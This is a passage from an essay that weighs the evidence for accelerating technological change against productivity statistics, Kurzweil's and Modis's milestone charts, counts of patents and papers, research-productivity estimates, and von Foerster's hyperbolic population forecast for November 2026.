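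Toffler's main economic claim was that output in the rich countries doubled about every fifteen years and that the doubling times were shrinking. A person who lived seventy years might therefore see output double five times, to 32 times its level at their birth. The table gives Gordon's figures for actual average annual growth in the United States.

| | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
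| Output | 3.71% | 3.17% | 1.35% |
| Output per hour of work | 2.82% | 1.75% | 0.97% |

If output had doubled every fifteen years, it would have grown more than eightfold between 1970 and 2016, but it grew about 3.5-fold. Computing and communications advanced very quickly in those decades, as Toffler expected, but growth in the overall economy slowed almost as soon as he had published.

In 1961 the economist Solomon Fabricant pointed out that American productivity had grown much faster since the First World War than before it. He was right, and he relied on a thorough statistical study rather than a feeling. But the 1960s turned out to be the last of the five fast decades. So even when premise 3 of the lifetime argument is true and supported by good data, premise 4, that the trend will continue, can be about to fail.

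### What a recurring feeling is worth as evidence

The feeling that change is accelerating is weaker evidence of a singularity the more often people have it in ordinary periods. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a singularity is beginning now, and that people would certainly have the feeling if it were. If they also have it in one ordinary period out of ten, having it now raises the chance to about 9%. If they have it in eight out of ten, the chance rises to only about 1.2%.

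Nobody knows how common the feeling of acceleration has been. Adams and Toffler are easy to find because they wrote memorably about it, while people who noticed nothing special left fewer accounts. Adams wrote that two generations, following the philosopher John Stuart Mill, had expected growth to settle into a stationary state. The feeling is therefore absent in some periods, which makes it somewhat more informative than the two famous cases suggest.

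Believers in acceleration can reasonably reply that if technology has been accelerating for centuries, each generation should notice it, and Adams, Toffler and today's sixty-year-olds were all correct. The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen takes roughly this view in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. He argues that more efficient technology frees time and resources for further invention, so progress speeds up in the long run despite temporary setbacks. He estimates that a letter carried on horseback for a month conveyed information at 0.03 bits per second, the telegraph at 3 and the first computer links of the 1960s at 300. By 2007, the best optical cables carried billions of bits per second. This series is clearly superexponential, since speeds grew by a far larger factor after the 1960s than in the century before. Heylighen extrapolates the general pattern to a singularity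 around 2040.

Information transmission is one of the fastest-improving things he could have chosen, and passenger travel would have led him to the opposite conclusion. His allowance for setbacks also makes the theory hard to test unless he says how long a setback may last. American productivity growth had been below its 1920–70 rate for nearly four decades when he wrote.

Even if the reply succeeds, it defends only premise 3. People had the same feeling in 1904, 1970 and 2026, so we can't use it to tell in which of those years, if any, a runaway began.

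### Two American lifetimes

The lifetime argument also implies that a recent lifetime contains more change than an earlier one. Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a history of living standards since the Civil War, argues that the opposite happened in the United States. The lives of a woman born in 1870 who lived to seventy and a man who turned seventy in 2026 illustrate his argument.

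The woman was born into a house without electricity. Working families carried water in from outside and heated it over an open fire, and some people bathed once a month. By 1940, nearly all urban homes had electricity, 94% had running water and sewer pipes, 73% had gas for heating and cooking, and 56% had a refrigerator. Farms got electricity and plumbing later. Cars largely replaced horses in her lifetime. Americans registered 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and almost 27 million in 1930, about nine for every ten households.

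Television, home freezers, antibiotics, interstate highways and passenger jets arrived between 1940 and 1970. Gordon considers these important but thinks many of them built on inventions from before 1940, as the airliner built on the engine and the aeroplane. The man who is now seventy was born midway through that period. Since he was fourteen, he has seen the personal computer, the web and the mobile phone arrive, but in Gordon's view the microwave oven is the only new kitchen appliance of much importance. Cars have become safer and more convenient but still do the same job.

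Life expectancy has also risen more slowly since 1970. An American born in 1870 could expect to live to 45, one born in 1940 to about 63 and one born in 1970 to 72, a gain of 27 years in a century. The figure for 2015 was 78.7, so the average yearly gain after 1970 was little more than half that of the previous century. This comparison slightly understates recent medical progress, because saving an infant adds far more years to the average than curing a seventy-year-old.

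Gordon prefers to measure technical progress by total factor productivity, the output that more labour and capital do not explain. By his figures, it grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970, about three times as fast as in the previous three decades. Growth then slowed to 0.57% a year until 1994, rose to about 1% until 2004 and fell to about 0.4% in the following decade.

The slow growth before 1920 is hard to match to people's experience, since electric light and cars first appeared in that period. The economic historian Paul David attributed the mismatch to a delay. Edison opened his Manhattan power station in 1882, but factories took almost four decades to reorganise around cheap electricity. People can therefore see a technology long before it affects productivity, and a feeling of rapid change may be right even when the statistics don't yet reflect it.

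### Gordon's critics and his forecast

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, objects that recent slow growth is a poor guide to the future. He argues that technology gives science better instruments, such as the telescope and microscope in the past, and that science then makes new technology possible. Computers and gene sequencing are newer examples, and they could speed up discovery even if each new idea now takes more researchers. Mokyr's argument is a reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't contradict Gordon's account of what has happened since 1970.

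Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, disputes the measurement. Gross domestic product counts what people pay for, so a free map, encyclopedia or video call hardly appears in it, however much people value it. "Computing Bounty: GDP and Beyond" is a chapter he wrote with Andrew McAfee for a collection on the growth slowdown edited by Brink Lindsey. Gordon accepts that the figures leave out a great deal, but replies that they left out even more before 1970, such as the value of clean running water, indoor bathrooms and the survival of infants. If he is right, perfect statistics would make the slowdown look worse. He also considers information technology a limited part of life, since all spending on electronic entertainment, communications and computing was about 7% of the American economy in 2014.

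Brynjolfsson's other objection applies David's point about delay to AI. Companies first spend years on training, software and reorganisation, which the statistics mostly don't count as investment, and the measured gains come later. The surge in productivity between 1996 and 2004 is a precedent, because it came well after computers had spread through offices. But it lasted only eight years, which supports Gordon's view.

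In *Off Its Pinnacle*, Gordon (2016) forecast that output per person would grow by only 0.80% a year in 2015–40. He started from average growth in output per hour of 1.38% a year in 1970–94 and 2004–15. He left out 1994–2004, when it grew by 2.26% a year, because he thought such a decade unlikely to recur. He then subtracted 0.18 points because education was improving more slowly, which gave 1.20% for output per hour, and another 0.4 points, mainly for the retirement of the baby boomers, to get output per person. This forecast also depends on the choice of period, since including the omitted decade raises the figure for output per hour from 1.20% to about 1.4%.

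Gordon's forecast for growth in output per person has so far been much too low. In official US statistics, output per person grew by a little under 2% a year from 2015 to 2024. Even with no growth in 2025 and 2026, the average since 2015 would be about 1.4%. For his forecast to be right by 2040, growth would have to average roughly a quarter of a percent a year from 2024 on. Output per hour has also grown faster than he forecast, though by a smaller margin.

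An earlier forecast was too high at first. In *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, Gordon had predicted that output per person would grow by 1.50% a year between 2007 and 2027, which would have been the slowest growth of any two decades in American history. From 2006 to 2016 it grew by only 0.35% a year, counted per person aged 16 and over. An economist with more than a century of data expected too much from one decade and too little from the next, and someone relying on a single lifetime has little reason to expect to do better.

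### What a lifetime does establish

A person who has noticed technical change over a lifetime has still learned something, because for most of history there was little to notice. Income per person in the western world grew by an estimated 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1820, or about 4% over seventy years. In Britain between 1270 and 1700, it grew by 0.2% a year, or about 15% over seventy years. At the American rate of 2.11% a year for 1920–2014, income more than quadruples in that time. There were exceptions, such as the printing press, but the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, whom Toffler quotes, was broadly right that social change used to be too slow for one person to see.

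Unlike nearly all their ancestors, modern people see change within their own lifetimes. This is evidence that growth is well above zero, but it is little help in telling whether growth is speeding up. Over seventy years, income roughly quadruples whether annual growth rises steadily from 1% to 3% or falls steadily from 3% to 1%.

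## Choosing what to count: inventions, patents, papers and research output

Income figures can show that living standards grew, but measuring whether invention has sped up over the centuries requires counting something else, such as patents or papers, and the choice can decide the answer. Suppose an analyst has ten measures of technology. None has really accelerated, but each independently has a 10% chance of seeming to by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so an analyst who tries all ten and reports the most striking one will usually report an acceleration.

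As with private impressions, the remedy is to settle the rule before looking at the results. The rule has to specify what counts as an invention, who decides, whether to divide the total by population or by the number of researchers, and which result would count against acceleration. Few of the measures below meet this standard, and for some, a different unit reverses the finding.

### Kurzweil's law and his chart of great events

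In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so progress keeps getting faster. Successful technologies also attract more money, which can make the growth rate itself rise. His best evidence for a rising growth rate comes from computing. By his figures, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

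For technology as a whole, he claimed the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. (Continuous doubling gives about 14,800. The higher figure comes from crediting each decade with its final speed.) If he is right, technology now changes about six times as fast as it did in 2000. It is hard to see how anyone could check this, because nobody has defined a unit of progress. Like Adams's coal figures, a yearly gain that doubles every decade shows steady growth, not acceleration.

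The main evidence offered for the law is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, drew from a list of great events. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration. His source notes, *Countdown to Singularity*, cite geological research for the earliest dates, but accurate dates don't explain why some events are on the list and others aren't.

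### Why the line would be straight anyway

Suppose two people, one in 1900 and one in 2026, each make a list with two events from every tenfold span of years before their own time, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

| Years before the list was made | Years to the next event | Date on the 1900 list | Date on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,838 | about 8100 BC | about 7970 BC |
| 3,162 | 2,162 | about 1260 BC | about 1140 BC |
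| 1,000 | 684 | 900 | 1026 |
| 316 | 216 | 1584 | 1710 |
| 100 | 68 | 1800 | 1926 |
| 32 | 22 | 1868 | 1994 |

Every gap is 68% of the event's age. With k events per tenfold span, the rule is

gap = age × (1 − 10^(−1/k)),

and when one quantity is a fixed share of another, the two always form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Both list-makers get the same line, and both see history speeding up towards their own year. The real rate of invention doesn't enter the calculation. If one important invention had appeared every year for ten thousand years, each list-maker would have picked two out of the 9,000 from the oldest tenfold span and two out of the 90 from a recent one.

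The historian Andrey Korotayev complains in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that Kurzweil plotted the gaps between paradigm shifts instead of the number of shifts per year. That rate is 1 divided by the gap, so for the lists above it equals 1/(0.68 × age), which goes to infinity as the age approaches zero. His preferred chart would therefore show a singularity in 1900 for one list-maker and in 2026 for the other.

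The way people remember the past could plausibly explain why they make lists like this. Schmidhuber (2006), in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, suggests that both individuals and history books give equal memory space to longer and longer stretches of time as they go further back, so events from two to four lifetimes ago get about as much space as events from one to two lifetimes ago. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, had made such a list himself, in which the intervals between turning points keep halving and converge around 2040. He warned readers that he was born in 1963, would like to see the convergence, and might have chosen the history to fit that wish.

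Real lists have this property. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists fourteen milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. For each of the first eleven, the gap to the next milestone is between 44% and 75% of its age in 2000, although those ages range from 700,000 years to 97 years. Part of this regularity comes from the method. Modis (2025) explains in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* that he pooled 128 events from several lists, sorted them into time bins that get longer towards the past, and turned each cluster into one milestone. Such bins would merge the telephone and the aeroplane into one milestone if both had been invented 50,000 years ago.

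The chart would look much the same whether or not the pace of invention had changed, so it is poor evidence on the question. It is still very hard to believe that invention has kept a steady pace since the Stone Age.

### Old lists as a test

To separate history from memory, a researcher could draw the chart from old lists, such as the chronologies in encyclopedias published around 1900 and 1950, copying every dated entry that meets a rule fixed beforehand and measuring ages from the year of publication. If history is converging on 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity, the 1900 list should also converge on that year. In the example above, the gap between events is 68% of the time left before the singularity. Great events around 1900, 145 years before that date, should therefore have been about a century apart. If the 1900 chronology instead shows gaps of ten or twenty years just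 before publication, the convergence comes from the list-maker's viewpoint.

The researcher could also count how many events from 1800 to 1850 appear in chronologies published in 1900, 1950 and 2000. If the later ones list fewer, later authors have been forgetting events that once seemed important.

There seems to be no published study of this kind. Schmidhuber offers a thought experiment in which a historian in 1525 notes that Western printing began around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later and that the Reformation came 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 48 + 24 + 12 + ... = 96 years, so history should have converged around 1540. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues similarly in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that somebody who drew Kurzweil's chart in 1800 would have placed the singularity in 1800. The nearest thing to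 a real case is Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated a series of shrinking historical phases that ended in 1921 on his preferred dates.

Kurzweil replies to the charge of selection that the line doesn't depend on his own choice of events, because fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, all show the same trend. This answers the suspicion that he picked convenient events. Combining the lists can average out individual quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all the compilers share, and Schmidhuber points out that they were all contemporaries. Modis also compiled two of the fifteen lists himself.

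Kevin Drum noted in *The Singularity* (2005), a post for *Washington Monthly*, that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. When Drum extended the line to the previous month, it implied a major invention about every week. Kurzweil replied by email that one can't validly extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis, and he repeated this the next year in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He wrote that the chart was meant to show only that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past. This answers Drum's point about weekly inventions, but it also means that the chart can't support premise 4 of the lifetime argument, that the trend will continue. It doesn't answer Schmidhuber's objection, which concerns the past.

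### Modis: the same milestones and the opposite conclusion

One of Kurzweil's charts uses 28 milestones that Modis had compiled, running from the big bang to the 1990s. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) had concluded from them that change had already reached its maximum rate and would slow down. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the data fit both the first half of an S-shaped curve and a run-up to a singularity.

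Modis starts by assuming that all his milestones are equally important. He defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the added complexity is

ΔC = I / ΔT,

where I is a constant and ΔT is the gap in years. He then fits a bell-shaped curve to these values, using the milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. In the 2026 version, the curve peaks between the thirteenth milestone, the internet, and the fourteenth, AI. It puts the next milestone around 2050, and his fitted values imply that the one after that would come some 35 years later.

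The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the data do not show a slowdown yet. Modis also acknowledges that the milestones before the Renaissance hardly affect the shape of the curve. That leaves about five points to determine where it bends, so a close fit is weak evidence of a peak.

Modis's forecasts have done better than an exponential trend, though not by as much as he suggests. Modis (2012) calculated that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, which did not happen. In a later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he wrote that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that he had seen none, while his own curve put the next one at about 2033. He has since dated the AI milestone to 2023, ten years before his forecast and fifteen years after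 the exponential one. In 2002 he had put the peak in the past, but he has since moved it to the present.

Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone, so he is grading his own forecasts. He also finds that complexity peaks during the lives of the baby boomers, and that these will probably be the most interesting times in human evolution. That finding deserves as much suspicion as a chart on which history ends in the present generation.

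### Counting innovations, patents and papers

A longer list gives its compiler less room to choose what to include. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner used more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of innovations in each period by world population and found that the rate had peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about 7 innovations per billion people per year, roughly the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

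Dividing by population produces much of this decline. The world had roughly 0.55 billion people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so on Huebner's figures the same rate per head means about 4 innovations a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, or about twelve times as many. The rate per head is better for measuring how productive people are as inventors, but the total better reflects how much change they have to cope with.

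Kurzweil called Huebner's list arbitrary, but the same objection applies to Kurzweil's own lists. The futurist John Smart replied that much innovation now happens inside machines, where people compiling such lists don't notice it. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test without a way to count those innovations. Historians may also need decades to recognise which recent inventions matter, which would make the latest years look less inventive than they were, the opposite of the bias in Kurzweil's charts.

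Huebner also counted American patents per head and found a peak in 1915, but the rate has since passed that peak. The US patent office granted about 43,000 patents in 1915, or about 430 per million inhabitants. In 2019 it granted about 167,000 to American residents alone, or about 510 per million. The rise doesn't prove that Americans became more inventive, because the law changed too. Congress created a special appeals court for patents in 1982, and courts later made it easier to patent software.

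Scientific papers have multiplied for centuries, and Heylighen cites their growth as a sign of the explosive advance of science. In *Growth rates of modern science* (2021), Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz estimated that the number of papers has grown by an average of about 4% a year since the seventeenth century, doubling every 17 years. This is again steady growth, and it is a poor measure of discovery because universities reward scientists for publishing and one result can fill several papers.

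### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure what papers and patents do to their fields in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their index relies on a simple idea: if a paper changes its field, later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on. The index is

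CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. It runs from 1 for a complete break to −1 for work that consolidates what came before.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average five-year disruption score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. For patents, it fell by roughly 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of works grew enormously. The finding therefore doesn't support the idea that breakthroughs are coming faster, though it doesn't mean that they stopped.

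Citation habits can change the index without any change in science. Suppose 20 later papers cite a new paper, its references, or both. Of these, 12 cite only the new paper, 4 cite both and 4 cite only the references. The score is (12 − 4)/20, or 0.4. If authors start writing longer reference lists, and 6 of the 12 also cite one of the new paper's references, the score falls to (6 − 10)/20, or −0.2.

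The sharpest dispute concerns missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing both the paper and its references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that such entries had become rarer and that this explained the decline. For example, if ordinary papers always average 0.02 and the share with missing references falls from 10% to 1%, the average for all papers drops from 0.118 to about 0.03, or by 75%, even though science hasn't changed.

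Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when they leave those entries out, and that their critics' own regression shows one too. They also objected that the critics' database contained nearly three times as many papers without references as their own did. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder found in 2024 that much of the decline for patents disappears when the data include citations to patents from before 1976. Disruptiveness may well have declined somewhat, but the original figures of 90% or more are too uncertain to show how far science has slowed.

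### Semiconductors: a steady pace at a rising cost

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) how much research it takes to keep technology growing. They wrote growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, about 35% a year compounded continuously, held from the early 1970s to 2014. The four economists counted researchers by dividing companies' spending on chip research by the wages of skilled workers.

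| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in transistors per chip | 35% | 35% |
| Researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per unit of research | 35 points | 1.9 points |

The chips alone showed a steady exponential trend. But sustaining it took eighteen times as many researchers, so research productivity fell by almost 7% a year.

There were about 21.5 doublings in those 43 years. If the number of researchers grew by the same percentage from each doubling to the next, each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the last, since 1.144^21.5 is about 18. If the number of researchers had instead stayed fixed, and productivity depended only on how advanced the chips already were, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last. The first would have taken two years and the eleventh nearly eight.

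Bloom and his co-authors found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine as well as in chips. They estimated that, for the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

Their result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so in absolute terms the yearly gain per researcher rose about 165,000-fold. Percentages are the right choice for judging whether growth is accelerating, but the same data could be used to argue that researchers have never been so productive in absolute terms. Chip researchers also worked on power consumption and reliability, which transistor counts leave out, so the true fall in productivity was probably smaller.

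The chip record is a reason to be cautious about premise 4 of the lifetime argument. A trend can look effortless for forty years while the research effort behind it grows by 7% a year, and the number of human researchers can't grow at that rate forever. Machines that do research could supply the missing effort, and Good's argument relies on that possibility.

### From telephones to chatbots

Kurzweil declined to extend his milestone chart and pointed instead to one he considered fit for the purpose. It shows how many years inventions took to reach a quarter of the American population: 35 for the telephone, 31 for radio, 26 for television, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for the mobile phone and 7 for the web.

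These figures show faster adoption, but not at the speed Kurzweil's law requires. Adoption time fell to a fifth in the 115 years between the telephone (1876) and the web (1991), so it halved about every 50 years. Under Kurzweil's law, the pace of change doubles every ten years. Adoption time halved in about 13 years between the personal computer and the web, which is closer to his rate, but this compares only two inventions.

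The starting dates matter even more. Kurzweil counts television from a demonstration in 1926, when nobody could buy a set and watch programmes on it. American television began to spread in earnest in 1946, and more than a quarter of households had a set by 1952. Radio broadcasting began in 1920 and reached a quarter of households around 1928. If we count from when ordinary people could use them, television took about six years to spread that far and radio about eight, much the same as the web.

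ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they had seen. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024 and 34% by early 2025. The share passed a quarter between 15 and 27 months after launch, while the web took seven years to reach that level.

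That is very fast, but the comparison with the telephone is loose. A household with a telephone had paid for a line and kept it, whereas Pew counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT. The telephone company had to run a wire to every house, while ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and computers that people already owned. Heylighen notes that mobile phones spread faster than the web in most countries outside the United States because they were cheaper and easier to learn, so adoption speed partly reflects price and convenience. Here too, the result depends on the starting date. Chatbots took longer than the telephone if we count from 1966, the date of the first well-known chatbot, ELIZA.

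A fairer comparison would use products of the same kind, such as free online services, and count weekly users at the same number of months after launch. ChatGPT would still do extremely well. This would show that a new service can now reach people faster, which changes how people experience technology. It would not show that inventors produce important new things more often, or that those things improve faster. Tests of AI models measure improvement more directly.

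| Measure | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between great events (Kurzweil) | Gaps shrink steadily towards the present | A list that thins out the distant past gives the same line in any year |
| Complexity added by milestones (Modis) | The rate of change is peaking about now | The bend depends on about five points, and the latest gap is the shortest |
| Innovations per head (Huebner) | Peak in 1873, then decline | The yearly total still rose about twelvefold between 1600 and 2005 |
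| American patents per head | Peak in 1915, passed by 2019 | Changes in the law affect the count |
| Scientific papers | Steady growth of about 4% a year | Papers measure publishing more than discovery |
| Disruptiveness (Park, Leahey and Funk) | Large fall in the average, steady number of highly disruptive works | Missing references and longer reference lists can lower the score |
| Research productivity (Bloom and co-authors) | Constant growth in chips took 18 times as many researchers | The fall appears only when progress is a percentage |
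| Adoption time | From 35 years for the telephone to about two for ChatGPT | Starting dates, prices and definitions of a user all differ |

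## Projecting growth curves to a date: population and world output

Estimates of population and economic output go back thousands of years, and researchers have less freedom in choosing what to count for these than for inventions. Several researchers have fitted the estimates with curves that rise to infinity on a definite date, in one case Friday, November 13, 2026.

### The forecast for November 13, 2026

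The forecast came from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article for the journal *Science*, used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They noted that animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded. Fruit flies in a bottle, for example, multiply until competition stops them. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might protect itself better against hazards and grow faster. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, and the best fit was

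N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people in year t. As t approaches 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N goes to infinity. This kind of superexponential growth is known as hyperbolic. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

The table compares the formula with UN population estimates.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
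|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The forecast did well for a long time. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that it would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But in 1987 *Science* published a comment by Stuart Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, that the equation beat most demographers' projections throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it only around 1993.

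The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s, and by the 1980s it was 1.8% a year, while the formula required an average of 2.4%. The population stayed above the curve for another decade only because it had started above it. The growth rate is therefore a better first check than the level for whether a superexponential trend is continuing. Absolute gains don't reveal the slowdown, since they rose from about 67 million people a year in the 1960s to 88 million a year in the 1980s, after the growth rate had begun to fall.

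Joel Cohen, a mathematician and biologist who studies population, told *Popular Science* that von Foerster's picture was right at exactly the moment it stopped being right. The Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* quotes the remark.

The immediate cause of the failure was a falling birth rate. Von Foerster and his students had recommended halving the rate, and MacEachern notes that it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Population still grows by almost 1% a year because the death rate has fallen too.

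It is unclear how seriously the three meant their date. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) notes, and he had trained as a stage magician. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. But the fit was serious work, and their article gave the date a margin of error of only 5.5 years either way.

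That margin was much too narrow, because it covered only the scatter of the estimates around a curve of the chosen form. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, shows that with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the estimates reasonably well.

Von Foerster and colleagues had a better argument for their date. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, would have predicted a date within 300 years of theirs, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. If so, their curve avoids the main weakness of Kurzweil's milestone chart, on which observers in any century would find history converging on their own time. But the calculation shows only that the older figures agreed with the newer ones, because it compared these imaginary forecasts with the researchers' own forecast rather than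 with actual events.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Suppose that a quantity N grows in proportion to a power of its own size:

dN/dt = c × N^(1 + b).

The growth rate is then c × N^b, which is constant if b is zero and rises with N if b is greater than zero. Moving everything that contains N to one side and adding up the changes from the starting size N₀ gives

N₀^(−b) − N^(−b) = b × c × t.

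As N increases without limit, N^(−b) shrinks to zero, so N reaches infinity after a finite time:

t* = 1 / (b × c × N₀^b) = 1 / (b × starting growth rate).

Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's example of computers designed by ever faster programs is the case b = 1. With a smaller positive b, the doubling times shrink more slowly but still add up to a finite total.

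In von Foerster's formula, b is about 1.01 and the growth rate at the start of 1960 is 1.48%, so the projected date is 1/(1.01 × 0.0148), or about 67 years, after 1960. With the actual growth rate of the 1960s, about 2%, the same calculation gives 49 years and a date in 2009. A small difference in the starting rate therefore changes the date considerably.

No population can be infinite, so von Foerster's formula had to fail before the date at which it predicts an infinite population. Demographers in the 1960s pointed out that the population could not double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time is always about half the time remaining until that date, so it dropped below nine months in May 2025, and the predicted growth was biologically impossible from then on. Extended backwards, the formula gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long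 before the universe existed.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares this with physics, where an infinity in a model often indicates that the model must break down and something it leaves out must take over. He suggests treating the date at which the curve reaches infinity as a deadline for that breakdown. Growth might level off, collapse or continue more slowly before then, and the equation can't be used to predict which. A hyperbolic curve can still be a good model of the years before it breaks down, as this one was for about three decades.

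Ord also shows that superexponential growth need not reach infinity at any date. His example is

dA/dt = A × log A,

where the growth rate doubles every time A is squared. This is faster than any exponential curve, but A remains finite however long it grows. The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small step upward, and in this case the steps do not shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. So even somebody who has shown that growth was superexponential has not shown that it leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense. Rough estimates of ancient populations can hardly distinguish between the two kinds of growth.

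### Kremer: more people, more inventors

Von Foerster and his students had no economic theory of why larger populations should grow faster, but the economist Michael Kremer provided one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology leads to more people instead of higher incomes, as it mostly did before modern times. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, much as in von Foerster's formula.

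Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and this relation accounted for 92% of the variation. It also fit well when limited to the period after 200 BC, for which the evidence is better. But it was already failing when he wrote. It gives growth of 2.3% a year for the 1980 population of 4.45 billion, while the actual rate over the next decade was 1.8%.

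In his other test, Kremer compared societies that had no technological contact with one another for long periods. Those that started with more land, and so more people, had faster technological progress and population growth. This result is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single curve. There were few such societies, but the result supports a causal link from population to invention.

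Kremer also considered whether technology might have accelerated independently of population. To match the long record, each doubling of technology would have to make it advance eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but no such speed-up followed. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century but did not rise by anything close to another 1.5 points in the twentieth. This is evidence against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in which each technology speeds up the next. In Kremer's account, the past acceleration depended on a growing number of inventors.

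Kremer's fuller model explains why population growth stopped accelerating. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because their time has become more valuable. Population growth then slows without famine or overcrowding. Kremer added this feature when the slowdown was already visible, so the model didn't predict it, but it does explain why higher output stopped leading to more people.

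### Roodman: the same idea with chance included

World output might be a better measure than population, since richer people can also spend more on research. David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series begins in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices (4 million people times $400 each) and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

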